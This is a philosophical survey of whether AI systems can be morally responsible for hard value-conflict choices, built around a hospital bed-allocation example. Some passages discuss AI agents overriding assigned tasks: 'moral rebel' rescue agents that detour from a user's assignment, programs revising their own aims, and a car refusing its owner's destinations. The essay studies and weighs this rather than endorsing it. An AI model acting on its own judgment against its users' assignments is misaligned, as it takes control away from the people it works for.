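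Learning from past choices does not help. A doctor who gave Ben the bed may have preferred him all along, picked him arbitrarily, or come to prefer him after long deliberation. The hospital's records look the same in each case, so a program that learns from them will treat an arbitrary pick as evidence of what the doctor values.

Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without requiring it to recognize hard ones. Newer systems differ in degree, handling more kinds of decisions with less supervision. The argument shows why we should be careful about delegating to them, but not that they cannot be responsible, since a person who never noticed hard choices could still be to blame for what she did.

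### Detecting hard choices and passing them to people

Wang also suggests a way around the first premise, using an ensemble, which is a group of programs whose results a larger system combines. Each program uses a slightly different set of acceptable weights. If they all pick the same option, the system picks it too, and if they disagree, it reports a hard choice.

Three such programs, with weights of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65 on promises, would make different choices between Ana and Ben, and would still do so if Ben's outcome improved slightly. If the benefit of his outcome rose to 900, all three would pick him. Each program is an ordinary optimizer, so some systems built from optimizers can identify hard choices even though a single optimizer cannot. Wang offers the ensemble as a conceptual possibility and has not tested it.

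Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, see another obstacle, which is that parity is not transitive. Ben's original outcome may be on a par with Ana's, and Ana's with a slightly improved outcome for Ben, although the improved outcome is better than his original one. They think programmers would therefore have to label pairs of options instead of scoring each option separately, and 100 options make 4,950 pairs. The ensemble avoids this problem because its three programs produce the pattern in Ben and Ana's case from two scores for each outcome.

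But somebody has to supply the scores, and Laitinen and Sahlgren explain why measurements alone are not enough to determine them. A first car is very useful to its owner, while a tenth adds almost nothing. A machine with one part missing may be worthless, even though its other parts keep their value. Similarly, a hospital can easily record how many days a patient spends in intensive care, but the benefit to the patient does not rise in proportion to the number of days. A hospital that misjudged this benefit would enter the same error into all three programs, and they might all select the same wrong patient.

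People must also decide which weights are acceptable. Wang distinguishes cases where nobody knows the correct weight from cases where no single weight is correct. Yet if the hospital used the same three weights because it was unsure which was right, the programs would disagree in the same cases. Their disagreement would count as detecting a hard choice only because the people who picked the weights meant that no single one was correct.

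Wang rejects some simpler remedies, such as measuring how evenly a program's predictions are spread. A program that gives Ana and Ben a 50% chance each is less sure than one that gives them 10% and 90%. But it may be unsure either because it lacks information or because the options are equally good.

A language model can describe a choice as hard and list the considerations on each side, but Wang argues that it is only predicting what a decision-maker might write and has no objectives of its own to weigh. Developers could in principle train a model to predict which choices people find hard. However, few people can reliably tell a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty, and a small group of experts able to do so would not represent everyone else.

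Wang thinks that a language model would not be making a choice even if a hospital connected it to its bed system and its output moved a real patient, because it would work in the same way as a model that only writes text. But the way a system produces its output does not settle whether it is weighing reasons, just as an account of a doctor's nerve cells would not settle whether she is.

Chang wants machines to detect hard choices so that people can make them. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues against a rule that machines may only advise, because she doubts that any government could enforce it worldwide and because banks' programs already decide who gets a mortgage. She would let machines make choices for us, but a machine that reaches a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in Wang). More familiar kinds of oversight require a person to launch a weapon or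 let a person cancel a machine's output. Under Chang's proposal, the person steps in because of how the options compare.

Chang's proposal suits the hospital, where the program can wait while a doctor thinks. As Wang points out, it does not suit a car, which may face many hard choices on one journey and would be dangerous if it stopped for each of them. Even in the hospital, a program with too narrow a range of weights would keep cases it should pass to a doctor. The proposal divides decisions between people and machines, but it leaves open whether a machine could be responsible for the decisions it keeps, or for misjudging which ones to keep.

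### Whether a program can settle a hard choice

Suppose the program has correctly reported a hard choice and no doctor is available. It could pick a patient at random, but Wang does not count this as resolving the choice. To resolve a hard choice is to come to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning anything new about either. Wang then argues:

1. An agent can do this only by changing what it aims at.
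2. No known technology lets a program change its own aims as people change theirs.
3. No present program can therefore resolve a hard choice.

Some programs already modify their own reward functions in limited ways. Wang answers that human designers wrote the higher-level rules for these changes to serve their own purposes. A critic can object that a person's ways of rethinking her priorities also come from somewhere, such as her parents. Wang replies that people do not usually rethink their priorities for the sake of some higher authority. This resembles the comparison between design and manipulation, and the same answer applies. Aims that began in somebody else's purposes may still become one's own. Wang treats the second premise as a fact about current technology, supported by expert opinion, and thinks it is too early to say that it will always hold.

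Laitinen and Sahlgren reach a similar conclusion from Chang's account of commitment. They argue that creating a reason by committing oneself requires a will and a personal authority that others ought to respect. Robots have neither, so they cannot settle hard choices by committing themselves.

Designers cannot easily make this commitment for the systems either. Suppose they program the hospital's system to favour the promise whenever a promise and a medical benefit are on a par. The system then no longer treats Ana's case as hard. But if another patient would benefit slightly more than Ben, it may be unclear whether the built-in preference should still prevail, so the hard choice has moved to that case.

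Laitinen and Sahlgren also question whether designers have the standing to commit anybody in advance. They draw a comparison with meetings, since nobody can make a meeting's binding decisions before it takes place. Similarly, someone who rigs a voting machine has power over the result but has not cast the citizens' votes for them. The same doubt applies to the robot's users, because a robot that acts independently is not carrying out their choices. Users could choose its general settings, but new hard cases would arise under any settings. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user, but then it would no longer be fully autonomous.

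These points matter only if settling a hard choice requires a new reason. Laitinen and Sahlgren themselves suggest that a robot might treat both options as good enough and toss a coin. The hospital would lose little by this, since a doctor's personal commitment would not give Ben a reason to accept the result either.

An agent can also be responsible without committing itself. Goodman warns against what Chang calls drifting, and gives the example of the main character of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*. Goodman finds this character horrifying because of the way he drifts into murder. The character's lack of commitment does not excuse him, so a robot's lack of commitment would not by itself excuse the robot. The robot's excuse must be something more basic, such as having no will at all. Laitinen and Sahlgren assume that robots have no will, but they do not argue that no future robot could have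 one.

Wang argues that a random pick breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so releases the agent from part of its accountability. Most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all, but Wang infers that if they can, they can be accountable for hard choices only if they resolve them rather than pick at random. This inference seems too strong. A doctor who tosses a coin is not accountable for how it lands, but she is answerable for tossing it and for including only Ana and Ben. If a program could be answerable for anything, it could be answerable for choosing at random and for selecting the options.

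Wang does not recommend building programs that can resolve hard choices. A program that could revise its aims would be a better candidate for responsibility, but that freedom is also a reason not to let it decide. It might revise its aims in ways that people would not accept, and its decisions would be even harder to explain. People may also want to make certain trade-offs themselves.

### Extending moral truth beyond the data

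Before a program can weigh two claims, it has to identify what supports each. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz examines a hope expressed in 2024 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei suggested that true statements form a connected web, which would let a language model use what it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data.

An example from Nicholas Rescher shows how this could work. A grid of three rows and three columns contains exactly one cross. The cross is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. It follows that the right-hand column is empty, even if nobody has ever written that down. Queloz doubts that ethics works this way:

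1. The more closely truths are connected, the more easily a language model can get beyond gaps and errors in its data.
2. If there are several basic values that conflict, truths about what we ought to do are not fully connected or even consistent.
3. Language models will therefore find it harder to extend their knowledge of ethics than their knowledge of geography.

Two conflicting moral claims may both be true, whereas if two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken. For example, a hospital may have a duty to keep its promise to one patient and a duty to treat another who would benefit more, even if it cannot do both. The claim that is overridden remains true, as a moral remainder. A model that discarded one of the two claims to make its data consistent would therefore become less accurate.

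How much this matters depends on how disconnected ethical truths are from one another. The hospital has a duty to apologize to Ana if Ben gets the bed, whether it uses either of its scales or any weighting of the two, so a model could infer the same duty to a new patient. Where the values support no such inference, the doctor cannot make one either. Queloz claims only that progress will be harder, and that other ways to get beyond the training data may yet emerge. His argument concerns how far to trust language models and does not settle whether one that knew enough could be responsible.

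His second argument applies to any adviser. Even if a program listed every relevant consideration and predicted which ones people would find decisive, the doctor would still have to ask herself what to do, and only she can answer that question by acting. She would face it even if she resolved always to obey the program, because she would still have to decide when and how to carry out its advice.

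The same is true of advice from a senior colleague, so the objection is not specific to machines. The argument also depends on a person acting on the advice. If the program assigns the bed without consulting anyone, either the program faces the question of what to do or nobody does. Queloz adds that a decision can express what matters to a particular person, as when somebody chooses between philosophy and consulting. That is a good reason to choose one's own career, but Ana and Ben are unlikely to want the bed to depend on what the doctor discovers about herself. The argument does show that a doctor who follows a program's recommendation makes her own decision and cannot transfer her responsibility for it to the program.

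### Someone to bear the moral weight

Ana and Ben may still want a person to decide, for a reason that has nothing to do with the doctor's self-discovery. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, considers grave decisions by people who already have duties to those affected, such as doctors and judges:

1. A doctor who makes a life-changing decision about a patient owes that patient recognition as a moral equal.
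2. Recognition requires someone who understands what the decision means for that patient's life and takes responsibility for it.
3. AI systems cannot do this.
4. Leaving the decision to an AI system therefore fails to respect the patient, even if the system decides correctly.

Susienka calls the requirement in the second premise "bearing the moral weight." She supports the third premise by pointing out that AI systems have no self-consciousness or emotions and do not share human vulnerability. AI systems also judge each person by statistics about others who are similar in a few respects. Doctors use statistics too when they estimate Ben's chances from the records of earlier patients, but Susienka stresses that somebody then takes responsibility for applying the estimate to Ben.

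The obvious reply is to let the program recommend and have the doctor decide. The doctor could check the recommendation, adopt it as her own and explain it to Ana. Susienka doubts that this would work in practice. She cites Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise such systems may be reluctant to intervene, and may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for something they only partly control. But this is a prediction about how institutions behave, and a hospital could try to prove it wrong by giving doctors enough time to disagree with the program and not penalizing them when they do.

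Insisting on a human decision can also do harm. If a program were much better than doctors at judging who will survive, some patients would die for the sake of recognition. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people with experience of biased courts might prefer an AI judge. She wants the public to work out which decisions should come with a right to a human decision-maker.

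Susienka mainly concludes that AI should not make certain decisions, regardless of who could be held accountable for them. The third premise also implies that a system cannot be responsible in the full sense but, like Véliz's argument, it depends on what systems lack. Susienka adds that even a system able to bear the weight of such decisions would not have the obligations that people have to one another. This would extend her objection to every artificial system. However, doctors acquire many of their duties to patients by taking on a role, and she does not explain why a system with the right abilities could not acquire duties the same way.

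Susienka also thinks people harm themselves when they hand over grave decisions. Judges who have to apply a law to the person in front of them are more likely to ask whether the law is a good one. Similarly, a doctor who has to tell Ana that she has lost the bed may ask why the hospital promised it to her and why there are so few beds. A doctor who only reads out a program's result may stop asking these questions. This harm comes from what people stop doing, so it could arise even if the program were as responsible as any doctor.

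## Arguments for holding artificial systems responsible

Defenders of machine responsibility argue that a program is responsible, whatever it is made of, if it passes the test people apply to one another. For example, a head of department who asks a doctor about a decision wants to know whether she noticed what mattered, and whether she would have decided differently if the facts had been different. Many objections to machine responsibility are based on something machines lack, such as feelings or a will, but defenders reply that people rarely look for these things when they hold one another responsible.

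### Judging an agent by what it does

Fischer and Ravizza's account of control provides such a test, since it requires an agent to respond to reasons. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the account also requires ownership, meaning that the process behind the decision must be the agent's own and not the product of drugs, brainwashing or manipulation by others.

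The hospital can change the inputs to check whether its program responds to reasons. If the program gives Ben the bed, the staff can run it again with a test result showing that Ben does not need intensive care, or with a note that Ana would die on another ward, and see whether it gives Ana the bed instead. If its choices change in the right way across hundreds of such variations, it responds to the same considerations as a good doctor. Véliz would object that nothing matters to a program that cannot feel, but the test does not depend on anything mattering to the program.

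The ownership condition is harder to meet. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots, because they are engineered, cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. Defenders can reply by pointing to upbringing, as they do when design is compared to manipulation.

*Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* proposes that a system is an accountable agent if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, a condition that engineers could measure. A system is committed to a goal if it changes how it thinks when its internal limits change, so that it still does as well as its resources allow. For example, if a program that normally compares every patient in detail has only a second to decide, and it switches to a quick screening rule that still protects the sickest patients, it is committed to protecting them. The more severe the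 limits have to be before the system fails, the stronger its commitment.

Value conflict makes this harder to apply, because "as well as its resources allow" requires a single measure of doing well, and an engineer would have to choose the weight w to define that measure. She could test each commitment separately and find that the program is strongly committed to both values, but a doctor who cannot decide between Ana and Ben is also strongly committed to both.

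In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend a "mind-less morality", on which something can be a moral agent without having a mind. Whether it is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At that level, an agent must respond to its surroundings, change its state without an outside prompt, and adapt by changing the rules it follows. For example, nurses who see only admissions and allocations may observe a program gradually change how it allocates beds as it learns, so the program adapts at their level. It does not adapt at the level of a programmer who can also see the learning procedure, if she finds that the program only follows a fixed rule, as she may.

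Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on whatever the observer measures. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil to the extent that they violate it. Suppose the threshold is 7 points on each of the hospital's two invented scales, promises and benefit. None of the four outcomes reaches 7 on both, so the program does evil whatever it chooses. If the threshold is 6 points on each scale, only giving Ben the bed with an apology passes, with 6 for promises and 9 for benefit. Lowering the threshold by one point therefore turns a dilemma into an easy decision to give Ben the bed. The people who set the threshold have resolved the conflict, and the program only complies or fails to comply.

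Floridi and Sanders also claim less for machines than the term "moral agent" suggests, because they separate accountability from responsibility. A program is accountable in their sense if people can identify it as the source of a harm and correct it, but this does not make it fully responsible. Floridi's *Artificial agents and their moral nature* likewise concludes that artificial agents can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, so a critic who denies that programs deserve blame can accept both accounts.

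### Machines and companies

People also blame companies and states, although few believe that a company has feelings. Christian List argued in 2021 that some AI systems may be enough like these group agents to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, according to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022). If List is right, a harm that no individual human is responsible for need not leave a responsibility gap.

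A group can make a decision that can't be attributed to any of its members. Suppose a committee of three must apply the hospital's rule for deciding whether Ana or Ben gets the bed. Ana gets it if the promise to her is binding, she still needs intensive care, and Ben can safely wait. Otherwise, Ben gets it. The members vote on each condition.

| Member | Promise is binding | Ana needs intensive care | Ben can wait | Own verdict |
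|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | No | Yes | Ben |
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | No | Ben |
| Manager | No | Yes | Yes | Ben |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ana |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the committee gives Ana the bed, although all three members think Ben should have it. If Ben's family asks why, the committee can still give three reasons, and it can reopen the case if Ben gets worse. An agent can therefore be answerable for a decision that no single conscious mind reached.

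But conscious minds supplied every part of the committee's reasoning. Somebody who understood promises judged this one binding, and Ben's family can ask her why. People who would excuse a machine because it was designed can still blame a company, even though its founders designed it, because a company acts only through people. The analogy shows that a responsible agent need not be conscious as a whole, but not that an agent can be responsible when no part of it is conscious.

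Companies also have people who can apologize on their behalf and money to compensate those they harm. The law could give a program money or insurance. Waltermann calls it a misconception that AI systems cannot be legally responsible because they are not "real agents", but her point is about legal responsibility, not blameworthiness.

In a value conflict, the analogy may favour holding the hospital responsible instead of its program. The hospital is already a group agent, and the program is one of its ways of making decisions, like a committee or a department. If the board chose the weight given to promises, it can defend that weight or change it. Even if the weight came from training data, the hospital chose to allocate beds with the program.

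### Forms of responsibility that might suit machines

These arguments concern whether a machine has the properties that responsibility requires. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, starts instead from how people hold one another responsible. He draws on P. F. Strawson's 1962 account of the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, with which people respond to how others treat them. On the view Tigard develops, being responsible is explained by the practice of holding responsible, so to be responsible is to be a suitable target for these attitudes. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that much of the debate about machines continues an older dispute over how much these attitudes matter.

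Responses of this kind take several forms, and some may suit a target when others do not. For example, a parent can correct a toddler for biting without judging the child to have a bad character. Tigard draws on Watson and Shoemaker, who distinguish several ways of being responsible, to argue that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. The responses he considers for machines include sanctions that change how a system behaves and a moral education in which it learns from its mistakes. He doubts that sanctions would work on a system more intelligent than people. A machine cannot show remorse, but he notes that people fine companies even though companies are also unlikely to respond to punishment in the right way.

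Tigard accepts that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another. Critics such as R. Jay Wallace think an account of blame based on its effects doesn't fully explain attitudes like resentment, and may fail to distinguish wrongdoers from everyone else. An engineer could improve a program by adjusting it after a correct decision, and the adjustment would look the same as a sanction.

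This objection is especially serious when a choice is hard. Suppose the program starts with a weight of 0.59 on promises and gives Ben the bed. Ana's family complain, so the staff raise the weight to 0.61. The next time the program faces the same choice, it picks the patient in Ana's position. The other patient's family complain, and the staff lower the weight back to 0.59. If both choices are permissible, the staff have corrected the program twice when it had done nothing wrong, and its weight depends only on which family complained last.

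Sanctions make more sense when the program makes a definite mistake, such as ignoring the record of the promise or failing to refer a hard case to a doctor. People treat the doctor similarly. She doesn't deserve blame for picking Ben when the reasons favour neither patient, but she does deserve it if she never looked at Ana's file. Tigard's approach can therefore cover how a program handles a value conflict, even if it cannot show that the program deserves blame for the result.

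### The argument from the responsibility gap

Another argument does not need to show that programs resemble people or companies. It reaches the program by eliminating everyone else:

1. When an artificial system causes serious harm, somebody must be responsible.
2. No human had enough control or knowledge to be responsible.
3. The system is therefore responsible.

The claim about humans comes from Andreas Matthias, whose 2004 article first described the responsibility gap. As Danaher explains, people normally trace a machine's errors to its designers, owners or operators, because they control how it works. Matthias argued that doing so is no longer reasonable when a machine learns from experience and acts in ways that nobody specifically programmed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the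 less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

Matthias thought that society must either give up learning machines or accept that they will do things for which nobody can be held responsible. He did not conclude that the machine is responsible. Sparrow used a similar gap in responsibility to argue against autonomous weapons. Both rejected the claim that somebody is always responsible, and this argument for holding the machine responsible fails without that claim.

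That claim may mean that there is always a responsible agent, but this is false of landslides and of McConnell's case, in which a careful driver's car killed a boy on a sled. Or it may mean that there ought to be a responsible agent. In that case, the hospital has a reason to appoint somebody before it installs the program, but the need for a responsible agent is no evidence that the program is one.

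Tigard goes further in another article and denies that there is a gap at all. If responsibility traces back to a human, that human fills the supposed gap. If it traces to no human and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then no one can rightly be blamed, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. This argument removes the gap in blame, but Ana's family may still want an explanation and compensation.

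Danaher reports that a European Commission expert group distinguished five gaps that autonomous machines could create. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame and nobody to pay. Before any harm, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it and nobody disposed to take responsibility. The same person need not fill all five gaps. An insurance fund could pay Ana and a hospital manager could explain the decision to her, even if nobody deserved blame. Buddeberg (2026) observes in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that discussions of AI concentrate on attributing actions and assigning liability for them, and to some extent on who must justify them. Duties of care receive less attention, although people can assign them before anything goes wrong.

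The claim that no human had enough control or knowledge is also doubtful. Sven Nyholm argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, just as they can be for people who work under them, even if they do not control each step. Others compare learning machines with trained animals. The owner of a guard dog cannot predict every bite, but she knows that it might bite and can keep it on a lead.

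In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who, if anyone, is responsible for harms that nobody foresaw. Value conflicts often produce harms that people could have foreseen in general terms. The hospital's managers may not have known that the program would choose Ben over Ana on Saturday, but they knew that there would be more patients than beds and that some patients would have been made promises. They could foresee that the program would sometimes break a promise or deny somebody a greater benefit, and they could have asked how it would choose. If they never asked, their ignorance is a poor excuse. Matthias's argument is stronger when a program causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, for instance by learning to treat a missing telephone number as a sign that a patient is healthy.

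### Meaningful human control

One way to prevent responsibility gaps is to require meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it became clear that putting a person in charge of a machine achieves little if the machine acts too fast for the person to intervene. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into a general standard by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for human responsibility.

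Their tracking condition, the counterpart of responding to reasons, requires a decision-making system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" (quoted in Kozlovski). It must identify those reasons, weigh them and act on the result. The "system" includes the people and institutions around the machine as well as its software. If the hospital's program has no record of promises, the hospital can still satisfy the condition by having a nurse check every allocation against the promises staff have made.

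Tracing, which corresponds to ownership, requires at least one human to understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The doctor on duty meets this condition only if she has suitable training and the system lets her act on her responsibility, so the hospital cannot satisfy it simply by naming her. If she has ten seconds to approve each allocation and cannot see the alternatives, no human is in meaningful control, even if she signs every form.

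Meaningful human control keeps responsibility with people, so it does not support holding machines responsible. If people can satisfy its two conditions, there is less reason to look for a responsible machine.

### When the reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski argues that neither condition gives enough guidance in cases of what he calls reasons underdetermination, where the relevant reasons neither make one option better than the others nor make them all equally good. The term covers the hard choices that Chang attributes to parity, as well as cases that others explain by vagueness.

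He examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track. Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that it track only good reasons, not whatever motivates the user. A self-driving car would then refuse to help its owner flatten a neighbour's flower bed, which seems right. But it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, which many people would find intrusive. Another group of researchers would set explicit moral boundaries. The car could, for example, stay off lawns except in an emergency and never evaluate its passenger's destination. These two proposals reduce the number of reasons, but the remaining reasons may still not determine what the system should do. The promise to Ana and the benefit to Ben are both good reasons, and both belong within the boundaries of a system that allocates beds.

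Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ordering reasons by how closely they influence what the system does, from proximal to distal. For example, a driver's wish to drive her own car is a proximal reason, while safety is a more distal one. In their simplified rule, the car acts on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one, so it lets her drive but takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstacle. If each reason had an exact score, such a scheme could settle any conflict. Kozlovski objects that there may be no unit for measuring these scores. In his example, an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages has to balance justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. A computer could assign a number to each, but he thinks it would be absurd to say that it had discovered the best response by adding them up.

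In a hard choice between Ana and Ben, the instruction to act on the overall balance of reasons does not determine which patient to choose. If the condition were relaxed to let the system choose any option the reasons permit, a program that always chose the patient in Ben's position and one that always chose the patient in Ana's would both satisfy it. Kozlovski also says that a system responds appropriately only if it decides on the basis of reasons instead of by a random or arbitrary process. Taken strictly, this would rule out a lottery, even where it would be the fairest way to choose. He leaves the question of how a system should proceed to future research.

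Tracing responsibility is difficult when people have formal authority over decisions but cannot find out the reasons for them. Kozlovski takes an example from Kevin Baum and colleagues. Herbert has the final say on hiring at his company, and he rejects April's application because a program recommended it. The program is biased against Black women, but it does not show its reasoning, and Herbert justifiably trusts it because it is accredited. Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert is not directly to blame for the discrimination because he had no way of knowing about it. Kozlovski adds that Herbert can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why April was rejected, and that her rejection does not express his values, so he does little more than pass on the program's decision.

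The example shows that a company cannot make somebody responsible just by giving him the final decision. But Herbert's excuse does not shift the blame to the program. He is still answerable for relying on it, and the company is answerable for buying a program that does not show its reasons and for leaving him to approve its recommendations.

As a remedy, Baum and colleagues want programs to explain each recommendation by stating the reasons for and against it and how strong each reason was. Kozlovski points out that when a program uses thousands of variables, there may be no short list of reasons that mattered most. Exact strengths may also mislead if the values themselves are not precise. He thinks such an explanation may be enough to show that a decision did not rest on a plainly bad reason, such as April's race, but not to justify choosing one acceptable option over another.

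He illustrates the difference with an imagined meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. Creaminess is a reason to eat a banana, but it does not explain why the pear's sweetness counted for less. Similarly, "Ben would benefit more" gives Ana's family a reason for choosing Ben, but does not explain why the promise counted for less. Kozlovski argues that a doctor who has to answer for such a recommendation needs to know which trade-offs the designers built into the system.

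A hospital could give the doctor that information. Suppose a committee decided that any weight on promises from 0.55 to 0.65 was acceptable, and set the program to use 0.58 so that similar patients would receive similar treatment. The doctor can then truthfully tell Ana's family that the reasons favoured neither patient, that the hospital had chosen a weight in advance for consistency, and that this weight favoured Ben. Tracing is therefore still possible when the choice is open, but it becomes much harder if the program learned 0.58 from old records and nobody chose it.

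### Delegating tragic choices

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which the proposals so far have treated as something to fill or explain away. He reasons that the burden of responsibility can itself be harmful. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which obligations or values compete and no decision can reconcile them, so every option leaves a moral remainder.

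Like Williams and Tessman, Danaher thinks that such choices are common. Values such as freedom, equality, health and security do not obviously reduce to one scale, and each person is unique, so doing right by Ben does not fulfil an obligation to Ana. Danaher thinks his argument survives even if these claims are false, because people who believe them, or are unsure, will still feel torn and wonder afterwards whether they chose correctly. But a doctor can worry that she made a mistake without owing Ana anything, so this weaker claim establishes only a psychological burden.

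According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. One is illusionism, persuading oneself that the choice was not tragic. The doctor might tell herself that Ben's test results settled the matter and that the promise never counted. This spares her distress and lets her keep working, but it depends on a falsehood, and she may stop believing it if cases like Ana's keep coming up.

People can also delegate a choice to someone or something else. Danaher borrows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that legal authorities provide this service. Two farmers who disagree about how to share a field fairly can ask an arbitrator to divide it. The arbitrator must draw a line, because telling them to "divide it fairly" would leave them with the same disagreement. Delegation can settle disputes and bring in expertise, but it often moves the burden to other people. Social media companies,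 for instance, employ moderators to look at disturbing posts so that users do not have to, and many moderators find the work traumatic. People who delegate too much may also lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

The remaining strategy is responsibilisation, Danaher's term for facing the choice and accepting responsibility for it. People who do this exercise moral judgment and acknowledge what is lost. But it encourages others to blame them for a loss that somebody had to bear. With new technology, users may become what Madeleine Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for the failures of systems they have little control over.

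Danaher favors machines because they make delegation less burdensome. A program feels no distress after choosing between Ana and Ben. To gain this advantage, he argues, people must accept that "the machine cannot be responsible" and that they should not trace responsibility back to themselves. His view therefore assigns the machine no responsibility. The doctor and her colleagues feel relief before the decision, once they stop regarding the choice as theirs to make. Blaming them for the outcome would then be wrong, because the choice was not theirs.

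Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable and able to deal with the trade-offs involved. He also holds that people should keep enough decisions for themselves to maintain their moral judgment, and that if machines ever came to suffer from making such choices, the case for delegating to them would be weaker. His argument thus relies on machines' lack of feeling, which Véliz cites as a reason against holding them responsible.

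One objection is that a lottery would do just as well. If three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two, drawing lots is quick and unbiased, and requires no judgment about whose life is worth more. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often appropriate and notes that computers can run large ones. But sometimes people want the competing claims weighed. A health service that divides its budget among many hospitals and treatments faces more considerations than anyone can keep in mind, and these considerations are not evenly balanced.

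Ezio Di Nucci's work suggests a more serious objection, that delegating a decision does not reduce one's responsibility for the result. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for an allocation they made themselves, he asks, why should they escape responsibility by having a machine make it? Danaher gives three replies. The decision to delegate is separate from the tragic choice, and can be blameless even if the choice that follows is not. People who appreciate how tragic these choices are should be slow to blame anyone for delegating them. And arguably nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not they delegated it.

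The arbitrator example only partly supports the first reply. The farmers may not be responsible for where she drew the line, but she is, and they can ask her to explain it. When the hospital delegates to a program, nobody is in her position. If nobody should be responsible even without delegation, then the doctor deserves no blame for choosing Ben herself, and the hospital could tell her so and defend her against complaints instead of delegating. Danaher answers that people would still blame others and feel guilty, and that machines might help break this habit. That may be so, but the case for delegation then depends on a prediction about how people will react.

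Another objection is that Danaher's argument would help organizations escape blame they deserve, known as agency laundering. Danaher replies that there is no deserved blame to escape if nobody should be responsible for a tragic choice, but admits that people may falsely claim a choice was tragic. He therefore wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a decision, and suggests that insurance funds could compensate people for serious unexpected harm without finding anyone liable.

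Finally, delegation might make the burden heavier. A doctor can compromise between promises and health without saying how much each counts, but someone who programs the allocation may have to write the weights down. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues consider this an advantage of algorithms because it exposes trade-offs that human deciders can hide. Danaher accepts that some designs have this effect, but points out that others combine many factors without showing how. He thinks an opaque system may sometimes be better for tragic choices because it spares people the details.

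A weight that nobody can see is hard to reconcile with Danaher's own requirement that people be confident in how the system handles trade-offs. Testers could study the program's choices in thousands of invented cases, but they would then learn roughly what the weight was, and somebody would have to decide whether it was acceptable. He concedes that choosing between the three strategies is itself a kind of tragic choice, because each gives up something that the others preserve.

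Most of the burdens Tigard counts fall on the people who decide. The doctor's peace of mind does not help Ana, and an insurance payment would leave her without an explanation of why the hospital broke its promise. Tigard has argued elsewhere that medical practitioners should often take the blame for errors, and even for harms they could not have avoided. That may be too much to expect of a doctor who did nothing wrong. But the hospital made its promise to Ana before the program chose anyone, so delegating the choice does not release the hospital from what it owes her.

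## Tests of how artificial systems handle conflicting values

A responsible doctor recognizes a value conflict, weighs what is at stake and stands by her choice, and she or someone else then makes amends. Researchers can test whether an artificial system does some of this by giving it conflicts and recording how it responds. The easiest systems to study are agents whose programmers wrote explicit rules for such cases. Language models are harder to study because they learn how to choose during training, and nobody can work out how they choose by reading their code.

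### Agents that may depart from an assigned task

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulated a rescue vehicle that can carry two people. It drives around a grid of 20 by 20 cells containing five victims and five hazard zones that it is not supposed to enter. A user assigns it one victim, say John, whom it must reach within 45 time units. If it comes within five cells of another victim, it can stop for her, but it may then reach John too late. The assignment works like the hospital's promise to Ana, and the other victims give the vehicle a reason to break it.

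The researchers ran five designs on the same 1,000 randomly generated maps. The last column below shows how often each design rescued the assigned victim when entering a hazard zone broke the rule but took no extra time.

| Design | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Checks that a detour leaves time for the assigned victim | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
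| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The last two designs differ mainly in that the dutiful agent refuses any detour that would make it too late to rescue John. This raised the share of assigned victims it rescued from 50.7% to 81.1%, and the average number of people rescued per mission from 1.36 to 1.54.

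That result depends on how the other agents calculate. The utilitarian formula awards 50 points for picking somebody up and subtracts the time spent. It stops counting once the second victim is on board, so it leaves out John's death if he later dies because of the detour. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would often have gone to John first, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a short-sighted formula than against utilitarianism.

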